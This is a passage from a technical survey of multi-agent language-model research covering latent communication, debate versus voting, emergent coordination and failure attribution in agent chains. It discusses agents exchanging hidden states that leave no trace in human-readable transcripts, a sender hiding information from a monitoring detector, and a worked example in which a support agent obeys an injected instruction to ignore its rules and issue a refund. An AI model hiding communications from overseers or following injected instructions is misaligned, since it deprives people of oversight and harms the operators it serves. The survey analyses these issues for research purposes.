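| Model | MATH: single answer | MATH: fine-tuned team | MATH: ThoughtComm | GSM8K: single answer | GSM8K: fine-tuned team | GSM8K: ThoughtComm |
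|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.8% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 58.2% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6% | 75.8% | 93.0% | 67.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8% | 60.2% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.2% | 39.7% | 45.6% | 60.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.6% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 65.6% | 76.8% | 80.8% |

The gains on MATH are large, especially for a method that trains only small networks around the language models and leaves the models themselves unchanged. The paper's headline figures are average relative improvements of 67% over a single answer and 19% over the fine-tuned teams, but these match only the MATH results. On GSM8K, ThoughtComm's average improvement over the fine-tuned teams is about 3%, and with Llama-3-8B it did slightly worse than the fine-tuned team.

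### Are better scores evidence of recovered thoughts?

A higher score could come from the content of the thoughts, from the debate itself, or from a trained prefix that helps whatever it contains. The table has no row for an ordinary debate among untrained agents, which would show how much the debate contributes. The adapter's training rewards fluent text that stays close in meaning to what the agent would have written without the prefix, and doesn't reward agents for using the thoughts. Lengthening the prefix from one vector to sixteen changed accuracy by less than 5%, which could mean that one vector holds everything useful or that the content hardly matters.

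A simple way to test whether the content of shared thoughts improves accuracy is to give agents the thoughts from a different question. If accuracy stays the same, the content wasn't responsible for the gain. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) lists ThoughtComm among the systems whose developers did not run this test. Zhang and Emu ran it on LatentMAS, in which each agent passes on its KV cache, the keys and values that its attention heads have computed, so that the next agent can attend to them. On one set of maths problems, the caches raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points. Caches from other questions still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the content.

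*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) shows that the result depends on whether the receiver needs information from the sender. In one test, the sender saw four invented facts and the receiver answered a question about them. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly, compared with 23–25% when the sender had seen irrelevant facts. When the cache came from another question, about 64% of the answers matched that cache, so the receiver was clearly using it. On GSM8K, where the receiver can solve the problems alone, the same model scored 93.7% with either the right cache or one from another question. On medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4.

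Two other systems did much worse than LatentMAS in the test with invented facts. KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, scored about 9 points higher than it did with swapped caches. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts in C2C, which translates caches between different models.

Part of a team's advantage may not come from the latent channel. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts of LatentMAS's earlier agents but removed the latent inputs. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 72.9% to 79.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 64.2% to 81.6% for Qwen3-8B. With the latent inputs, many of the programs the models wrote were invalid. In Qwen3-8B, much of the damage came from a matrix that converts hidden states into inputs, so a better conversion might avoid it.

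When a communication channel is trained, the receiver can depend heavily on the content of the messages. In *LatBridge* (2026), replacing every message with one from another problem cut accuracy on MATH from 22.7% to 0.4%. This drop shows that the receiver used the messages, but it overstates how much the right ones helped, because a wrong message can reduce accuracy below what the receiver would achieve with no message.

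These experiments show that we can't tell from ThoughtComm's benchmark scores whether its thoughts are empty. Identifiable shared cognition is still a hypothesis for language models, although the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) already presents it as something that text communication "fundamentally lacks". The theory suggests a direct test. We could change one recovered thought, convert the list of thoughts back into hidden states with $\hat f$ and patch those states into the agents. Changing a shared thought should affect the answers of all the agents that hold it, while changing a private one should affect only its owner's.

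### What a human reader loses

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works, published up to July 2026, in which agents exchange embeddings, hidden states or KV caches, so that the sender doesn't have to write text and the receiver doesn't have to process it. These representations may also preserve alternatives and uncertainty that a short text would leave out. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can carry with a hidden state's raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because a message can have many tokens and, as Liu notes, a richer representation isn't necessarily more useful.

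The saving in time also depends on the hardware. Sending internal states is worthwhile only if it saves more time than the transfer takes, including the time to set it up, convert the states for the receiver and insert them. A KV cache grows with the length of the text, so a slow network can cancel the saving. Most of the methods also require the agents to run the same or closely related models.

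The main drawback for people is that the transcript no longer contains everything the agents passed to each other. In the incident-report chain, a KV cache could carry information about the valve to the diagnosing call even if the written summary omits it. The diagnosis might improve, but an engineer reading the transcript would find no source for it. For cases that need oversight, Liu recommends sending a short readable statement alongside the hidden message, with a way to check that the two agree.

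*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small network that reads facts from a KV cache and compares them with what the sender stated publicly. On artificial messages between copies of Qwen3-4B, it detected 93.1% of substituted messages at a 5% false-alarm rate. The network can only choose among answers listed in advance. It also reads a compressed copy of the cache, so a sender could hide information in the part that the compression discards.

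## Why can a group of agents behave differently from its members?

A group can be more accurate than its members even if they never communicate, because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that only a few of them make. Communication can undo this advantage by spreading one member's mistake to the others. Some groups may also coordinate, so that the group follows a pattern that doesn't appear in any single member. Researchers have good evidence for the effects of voting and shared mistakes, but the evidence for coordination is much weaker.

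### Debate as counting answers

In a typical debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, a vote decides the result. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most let every agent read every other agent's full messages, a choice based more on convention than on comparison with the alternatives.

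Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the exchange and how much from the vote. In their model, each agent keeps a count $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those.) After each round, it adds one to the count of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. If $c$ of the $n$ answers were right, its new belief in the right answer, number 1, is

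$$p_t = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}_{t-1} + c}{\sum_k \alpha^{(k)}_{t-1} + n}.$$

Suppose three agents each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/3.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |

The average belief afterwards, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 2/3 again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. To prove this in general, suppose each of the $n$ answers is right with probability $p$ on average. The expected number of right answers is then $np$, and adding $np$ right answers out of $n$ to counts whose share is already $p$ leaves the share at $p$.

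The proof requires each agent to have the same average belief as the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. If they are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, an agent's belief can drift towards its neighbours' beliefs, but the group's average still has no tendency to rise or fall.

Voting does improve the odds. Before any debate, each agent is right 67% of the time, but a majority of the three is right with probability $8/27+12/27$, or 74%. After one round of debate, the majority is right only 72% of the time. Each agent is still right 67% of the time on average, but all three have updated on the same round of answers, which may have favored the right answer or a wrong one by chance. They therefore make the same mistakes more often, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

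A vote also amplifies the most likely answer. If each agent has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong ones, a large enough group will almost always vote for the right one. (In this case, the guarantee that Choi and colleagues prove applies only to groups of more than 100 agents.) If the most likely answer is wrong, a larger group will be wrong more often.

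The model leaves out the main reason for having a debate. Its agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct proof has no more weight than a guess. The theorem therefore describes debates among agents that can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. We need experiments to find out whether real models can.

### How well the counting model fits

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote without debate 76.9%, and the best of nine debate settings 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did better than the vote on some tasks. With Qwen, it scored up to 2.7 points higher on common-sense questions.

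Earlier studies reported that debate beats voting, and part of the disagreement may come from the software that extracts the final answers. On the GSM8K maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When the researchers told the agents to put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

If beliefs are a martingale, the agents' average accuracy should stay level from round to round. On most tasks it did, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% between the first and fifth rounds. The published figures seem to start after the first exchange. By then, Qwen's agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, whereas single agents scored 81%. If these numbers are comparable, the first exchange lowered accuracy sharply, which the theorem doesn't predict.

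In the model, debate improves beliefs only if something favours right answers. When Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but this requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions nudged agents towards the majority's answer instead. They reached about 76%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

Later work looks for other ways to favour right answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to more confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training agents to evaluate the discussion privately before they update. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem also doesn't extend to creative writing,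 because creative writing has no fixed list of answers to count.

### An agent's own leaning and the pull of its peers

A second theory gives messages a more interesting role. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, use a formula that Estornell and Liu derived in 2024 from Xie and colleagues' account of prompts as evidence about a hidden concept $\theta$. If $x$ is the question and $z_j^{(t)}$ is agent $j$'s message in round $t$, the probability of agent $i$'s next message is proportional to

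$$\sum_\theta \underbrace{P(z_i^{(t+1)}\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}_{\text{the agent's own ability and leaning}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{j} P(z_j^{(t)}\mid\theta)}_{\text{skew from the messages}}.$$

Suppose an agent's own odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the right concept, and each answer it reads is three times as likely under the concept it supports. The agent reads its own earlier answer, which was right, and two wrong answers from its peers. The odds become $2\times3$ to $3\times3$, or 2 to 3, so its belief in the right concept falls from 67% to 40%.

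Taking the product counts every message as independent evidence. But copies of one model often make the same mistake for the same reason, so two such mistakes should count as little more than one.

According to this theory, debate should usually help when most agents start out right and hurt when most start out wrong. Average accuracy can still stay level, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In the counting model, a single good message is just one more vote, but in the concept theory, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains, one message that strongly fits the right concept raises expected accuracy in the next round.

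Jin and colleagues compared a vote over independent answers, a debate among three agents, and their own method, which adds a memory of past debates. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Vote | Debate | Debate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

On hard maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 82.1% with debate and 67.1% with voting, which is strong evidence that voting doesn't always account for nearly all of debate's benefit. However, debate also lets each agent reconsider its own answer, and this comparison doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of reading other agents' messages.

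The memory records which agents were right in similar debates, and the method uses this to label each message as more or less reliable. In the formula, this amounts to raising a message's factor to a power. With a power of one half for the two wrong messages in the example, the odds return to 2 to 1. On economics questions that most of the Qwen2.5-7B agents initially got wrong, ordinary debate reached the right answer 17.6% of the time, and the full method did so 29.4% of the time. This useful gain depends on feedback from outside the debate, so it doesn't show that agents can find the truth just by talking.

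### Agreement without independent evidence

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested the effect of reconsidering by letting agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. On a set of hard exam questions, these isolated agents did at least as well as debating agents for all three models tested. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates answer changes that happen when an agent reconsiders alone from those that follow its peers' answers or reasoning.

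Batra and colleagues used the same kind of control with three small models on a benchmark of 2,400 questions. On the questions where they could compare accuracy, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial majority vote for two models, and the third model's gain was too small to be sure of. But the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after they debated than after they reconsidered alone. Over twelve rounds of debate, the three agents' answers became equivalent to roughly one independent opinion.

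A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the correctness of any two agents has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ agents are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three agents with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.15. If three diagnosing agents at the chemical plant all blame the operator after a discussion, an engineer shouldn't treat this as three separate diagnoses.

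Models in a debate sometimes hardly change their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in 92–97% of comparisons.

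This stability is consistent with a martingale but doesn't fit the counting model well, because in that model every opposing answer shifts an agent's belief. Qian measured the probability that two open-weight models gave to the option they already held. After a peer pushed back, that probability rose by 3.0 percentage points on average in one model and fell by 1.3 in the other. A level average can therefore mean that changes cancel out or that there are few changes. We can't tell from these results whether the same models would stick to a wrong answer on a factual question.

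### Information that only the whole group has

To find out whether agents coordinate, we need a measure of what the group's behaviour reveals beyond the behaviour of its members. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses

$$S(\ell) = I(V_t; V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+\ell}).$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does in round $t$, $V_t$ describes the group as a whole, and $I$ is mutual information, in bits. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its state $\ell$ rounds later. The second adds up how well each agent alone predicts that later state. A positive score indicates synergy, which is information that the agents carry jointly but not individually.

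Suppose two agents each produce a random bit in every round, but their bits either match in every round or differ in every round. Let $V$ be the XOR of the two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). The current value of $V$ determines its later value, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. The first agent's bit alone gives no information about later $V$, because the second agent's bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it. The same is true of the second agent's bit, so $S = 1-0-0 = 1$.

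| What the agents produce | Group predicts its future | Agents predict it separately | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits with a lasting XOR | 1 bit | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Two copies of one lasting bit | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 |
| Both kinds of bit at once | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 |

The second row shows why the score can be negative. Both agents carry the same bit, and the formula subtracts it once for each agent. Ten copies would give a score of −9. In the third row, the lasting XOR is still there, but the redundant bit cancels it out in the score. A score of zero or below therefore doesn't rule out synergy, especially in a large group of agents that behave alike.

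### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied this measure to a guessing game. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

A sensible strategy for one player fails here if everyone uses it. With a target of 123, ten guesses of 12 add up to 120 and ten guesses of 13 add up to 130, so the group can alternate between them forever. It would reach 123 if seven agents guessed 12 and three guessed 13. Some agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then kept repeating the same reasoning without accounting for the other agents' changing guesses.

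Riedl compared three prompts, using 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Groups succeeded at similar rates with all three prompts.

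In the measure, $X_{k,t}$ was how far an agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and $V_t$ was the group's total error. One control shuffled the guesses among agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another shuffled the rounds in short blocks, which breaks most of the connection between earlier and later behaviour. Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that always guessed the midpoint.

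Only about 3.5% of groups had a score significant at the 5% level, fewer than we would expect by chance. But combining all the groups gave a highly significant result, and the typical score was slightly above zero after correction for chance. This suggests a weak effect spread over many groups, although a few extreme groups can dominate a combined test. The plain prompt gave the clearest positive result, so a positive score doesn't mean the coordination is useful.

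Riedl's second measure is how much of two agents' joint next move can be predicted only from both agents together. It was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error. The result was clearly above zero only with the third prompt, and the third agent added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Agents with that prompt also differed more consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned a collection of agents into a group with complementary roles and a shared goal.

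That conclusion depends on the choice of control. In one version of the pair test, which sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups with the third prompt showed more synergy than the simulated midpoint guessers ($p=0.025$). When Riedl removed a simple time trend instead, the same groups showed no such excess ($p=0.99$). The third prompt also told agents to complement one another, so their roles are evidence that instructions can produce coordination, not that coordination arises spontaneously. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often.

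### What converges in a discussion

Agents that can read one another's messages may become more alike without coordinating in this sense. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models had to give an online comment a short thematic label. The models took turns for one to five rounds and saw one-sentence summaries of what the others had written.

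The wording of the labels generally became more similar with more rounds, and the models' language became more certain. The instructions strongly affected how similar the wording became. Prompting for a social scientist's perspective produced the least similar labels.

Parfenova and colleagues also converted the labels into points in a space of meanings and estimated how many dimensions the points fill. The estimate fell from 7.66 to 0.42 with five models and from 7.94 to 0.64 with three, but hardly changed with two (13.55 to 13.11). The researchers interpret the drop as a narrowing of meaning. But the method relies on each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, so near-copies of a label could lower the estimate considerably. A value below one is also hard to interpret as a number of dimensions.

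Convergence helped in some discussions and hurt in others. In one, the models started with labels such as "Challenging Media Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media", and settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main idea. In another, five models dropped "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and three other labels and all agreed on "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which lost their separate interpretations. Since no models revised their labels alone for comparison, we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the discussion.

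### Is any of this "emergence"?

Researchers often call surprising group behaviour emergent. In a well-known simulation from 2023, for example, agents in a small virtual community coordinated a Valentine's Day party. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and finds that only a few define a clear way to measure it. Most describe the events that stood out, which makes it hard to distinguish coordination from coincidence or from what a capable model would do anyway.

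La Malfa and colleagues also argue more broadly that many of these systems lack features that decades of research on multi-agent systems would require. Developers usually train language models to respond to users, not to cooperate or compete with other agents. A central program often decides which agent acts and when, whereas traditional agents act independently and may have to handle messages that arrive while they are busy. The researchers found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss such asynchronous interaction, in a field with more than 1,400 papers.

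They also present the opposing view that a strict benchmark might miss behaviour nobody anticipated, whereas biologists learned a great deal about bird flocks and ant colonies by observing them. This is a good argument for continuing to observe, but it doesn't justify claims about coordination that no observation could contradict.

The measures in this section answer part of the criticism because they can give a negative result. The martingale theorem describes what should happen in a debate if arguments make no difference. Testing agents that reconsider alone shows how much they improve without communication, and Riedl's criterion compares a group's predictability with that of its members. Emergence needs a clear definition, because if it only means that a group has a property its members lack, a majority vote that is more accurate than the individual voters counts as emergence.

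Synergy is a more demanding standard, but it doesn't imply planning or understanding. A short program can get a perfect score by producing two random bits whose XOR stays the same over time. The result also depends on which property of the group the researcher chooses as $V$. A positive score wouldn't answer the rest of the criticism, because Riedl's agents have no way to negotiate and each guess once per round, when a program prompts them.

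## When a chain of agents fails, which step caused it?

Sometimes no single step caused the failure. When experts have identified one, methods from 2026 that analyze the log pick the same step in about half of short runs and fewer than a third of long ones. Changing a step and rerunning the ones after it gives better evidence, but it takes more computation, and the result depends on what counts as a correction. In one case study, examining the model's internals helped researchers predict and prevent an error but did not explain it.

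### Kinds of failure and decisive errors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs of multi-agent systems. These failures fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Annotators agreed well on how to apply the categories (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The full collection has more than 1,600 labelled logs.

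A taxonomy like this helps a developer who has a thousand failed runs and wants to know which problems are common. It helps less with a single run, because several labels may fit, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one per run. In the incident-report chain, "left out necessary information" would fit the summarising call and "didn't ask for missing information" would fit the diagnosing call. An engineer would still have to work out which call to fix.

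Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a benchmark called Who&When. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tilde\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. An error is decisive if correcting it turns failure into success, and the benchmark blames the earliest one:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\underset{(i,t):\,Z(\tilde\tau^{(i,t)})=0}{\arg\min}\ t.$$

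The definition needs the word "earliest" because correcting the last step always works if we can replace its wrong answer with the right one. If a summary that mentioned the valve would have led to the right diagnosis, the summarising call caused the failure under this definition, even though the diagnosing call could have replied that the summary didn't establish a cause.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on web-search and reasoning tasks. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of them, averaging about 9 steps each. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average about 52 steps. In the first tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step.

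The labels are uncertain. The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments and settled the final labels by discussion. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because the agents ignored a limit of five minutes' walk. It was unclear whether to blame the coordinating agent at step 14 or the browsing agent at step 16. An answer that differs from such a label may still be reasonable, so we shouldn't expect even an excellent method to score 100%.

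### Judging from the log

Most methods give the log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), they generally don't specify which agents can send messages to which. The simplest methods show the model the whole log at once, reveal it step by step, or repeatedly ask which half contains the error.

The simplest version still works poorly with a better model. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, given the whole log, found the labelled step in 15.9% of the short runs and in only 2 of the 58 long ones. The tests didn't include the strongest current models, which may do better.

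Newer methods first turn the log into a graph of how the steps depend on one another. In CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, a language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then writes success criteria for each subtask and works backwards from the subtasks that didn't meet them. Finally, it discards errors that an earlier step caused or a later step corrected. The paper calls this last stage counterfactual attribution, but the model only reasons about what would have happened and doesn't rerun any steps.

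The table compares CHIEF with simpler methods and with FAMAS, a 2025 method that repeats the whole task many times and looks for statistical patterns across the runs. All the methods that read logs were given the right answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent, short / long runs | Right step, short / long runs | Tokens per failed run, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% | None |
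| Whole log at once | 61.1% / 50.0% | 13.5% / 5.2% | 5,833 / 21,581 |
| Step by step | 39.7% / 36.0% | 27.4% / 6.6% | 6,533 / 87,720 |
| FAMAS | 55.6% / 62.1% | 23.8% / 41.4% | 116,660 / 431,620 |
| CHIEF | 76.8% / 77.6% | 52.0% / 29.3% | 19,504 / 55,085 |

On short runs, a model that read the whole log at once identified the step that caused the failure less often than random guessing would. CHIEF did much better. Even without being given the task's correct answer, it found the step in 45.6% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones. But on long runs FAMAS, which repeats the task, found 24 of the 58 labelled steps, compared with 17 for CHIEF. This suggests that repeating the task provides evidence a single log doesn't contain, though FAMAS used almost eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

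CHIEF may also do worse on unfamiliar work. It divides a run into subtasks by looking up worked solutions to similar tasks, and those solutions come from the same two collections as the benchmark's tasks. The researchers excluded the task under test, but an engineer at the plant would probably have no collection of solutions to similar tasks.

DCFA, published in September 2026, builds a dependency graph and then uses a second model to predict what would happen if certain steps were corrected. It correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 53.2% of short runs and 24.1% of long ones, using the best-performing model for each. Adding the predictions raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the time per run from 32 seconds to five minutes.

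A small model can also learn the task. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model criticise a first guess, then trained the model on the criticism. Without the right answers, it identified the responsible agent in 69% of short runs and the responsible step in 38%. All the scores are multiples of 1/42, so the test set apparently had only 42 runs, and a single run changes a score by more than two percentage points.

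Xia and colleagues found that the methods often wrongly blamed agents that check results or retrieve information late in a run. These agents do often cause failures, but they also work at the point where earlier mistakes first become visible. In the incident-report chain, the wrong cause appears in the diagnosing call's answer, and nothing in the summary shows that the valve was left out.

One way to improve a judge is to let it execute code and tests while it investigates a failed run, as the system in *Verifying the Verifiers* can. The system's best configuration nearly matched the agreement between humans (a kappa of 0.833), though how much execution helped depended on the model. Weaker models too often blamed the failure on a defective task and wrote plausible defences of the agent.

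### Changing a step and running the rest

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes finding the cause of a failure by experiment. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

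The method treats the run as a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on earlier ones:

$$\tau=[s_0,(a_1,o_1),(a_2,o_2),\ldots,(a_n,o_n),y].$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the result that a tool returns, and $y$ is a score for the outcome. The model draws each action at random from a distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$, where $s_k$ is everything it can read at that step. To test step $k$, the software does the following:

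1. It keeps all the earlier steps as they were and rebuilds the exact prompt for step $k$.
2. It has the same model draw the action again.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, making new decisions at every later step.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the original outcome, with a confidence interval for the difference.

Activation patching applies the same idea to a hidden state inside a model. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model.

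Suppose the summary in one run of the incident-report chain omitted the valve and the diagnosis was wrong. As before, 70% of summaries mention the valve, and a mention raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 5% to 95%. If we redraw the summary and rerun the diagnosis, the chain succeeds 68% of the time. If we keep the bad summary and redraw only the diagnosis, it succeeds 5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the summary mattered more, and an engineer could get it without knowing anything about the model's internals.

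A large effect doesn't always identify the cause, though. Suppose an earlier call only gave the incident report a file name. Redrawing the file name and rerunning everything after it also gives a success rate of 68%, because that redraws the summary too. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, since the outcome is more or less settled after that point.

This rule can give a different answer if we do more reruns. With 20 reruns of the diagnosis, we would expect about one success, which is too few to be sure of any effect, so the rule identifies the summary as the cause. With 200, we would expect about ten, which is enough to show that the effect isn't zero, so the rule identifies the diagnosis instead. Requiring a minimum effect size would avoid this.

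Reruns have practical problems as well. Commercial services can return different outputs for the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable token, so Shah's software reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. Investigators must simulate tools that have real effects, so that a test doesn't issue the refund again. Xia and colleagues add that in a multi-agent system, one changed step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination, which can make conclusions from replays unstable. Averaging over many reruns reduces the effect of randomness, but each rerun takes about as much computation as the part of the run it repeats.

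Shah tested the method on small artificial runs with known causes, and it found the right step. But these tests don't show how well it works on real failures like those in Who&When.

### When two steps share the blame

Now suppose the diagnosing call is also faulty and tends to blame a person even when the summary mentions a mechanical cause. Repairing only the summary gives the right diagnosis in 10% of runs. Repairing only the decision also gives 10%, because the diagnosing call has to guess when the summary doesn't mention the valve. Repairing both gives 90%, and repairing neither gives 0%.

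If we test one repair at a time, each step gets credit for 10 percentage points, or 20 in total, but both repairs together add 90. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each repair adds over every order in which we could make the repairs.

| Order of repairs | Gain from repairing the summary | Gain from repairing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summary first | 10 points | 80 points |
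| Decision first | 80 points | 10 points |
| Average | 45 points | 45 points |

In general, if $v(S)$ is the success rate after repairing the set $S$ of steps, the credit for step $i$ out of $n$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The credits always add up to the total gain, here 90 points, but the engineer can't tell from them how many steps to repair. Imagine another chain in which either repair alone gives 90%, and both together also give 90%. Testing one repair at a time credits each step with 90 points, or 180 in total, which is twice the actual gain. Each step's Shapley value is again 45 points, even though this chain needs only one repair and the other needs two. The success rate for each combination of repairs is therefore worth reporting alongside the credits.

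Looking for a single decisive error works badly in both chains. In the chain that needs two repairs, neither repair alone reliably turns failure into success, so there may be no decisive error. In the other, both errors are decisive, and the benchmark counts the summary as the cause only because it came first.

When a chain needs two repairs, DCFA blames the step whose correction helps most. It corrects the steps in the order they happened and measures what each correction adds to those before it. In the incident-report chain, this would give the summary 10 points and the decision 80, using only the first row of the table. Whenever two repairs are needed, this fixed order shifts blame toward the later step.

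The paper's own case has the same structure. Three agents had to find the character missing from a short program in an obscure programming language. At step 8, one agent found only some of the language's definitions. At step 9, another passed them on without checking. At step 12, a third made up a solution, which led to the wrong answer. DCFA identified step 12 as the cause, as the experts had. Still, an engineer who wanted to prevent such failures might reasonably start with the incomplete search.

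Shah tested the Shapley calculation on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the correct credit is 0.455 each. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Testing one step at a time gives much larger effects. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, while redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These effects add up to 161 percentage points, although the failure rate falls by at most 91.

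The exact calculation is impractical for long runs. Fifty steps have about $10^{15}$ combinations, so the software samples some of the possible orders of the steps. Even one order takes about 1,000 reruns if we test each step 20 times.

### What counts as a repair?

Redrawing a step finds only errors that the model sometimes avoids. If the summarising call left out the valve in every draw, redrawing it would not change the outcome, and we would wrongly conclude that the call didn't cause the failure. To catch such errors, we have to replace the step with a better one.

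*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents that work in several steps. For each step of a failed run, a language model suggests three small corrections. The software then works out whether the rest of the run would have succeeded with each correction, and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

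| Task | Failed runs repaired | How the software determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 52.4% | A language model predicted it |
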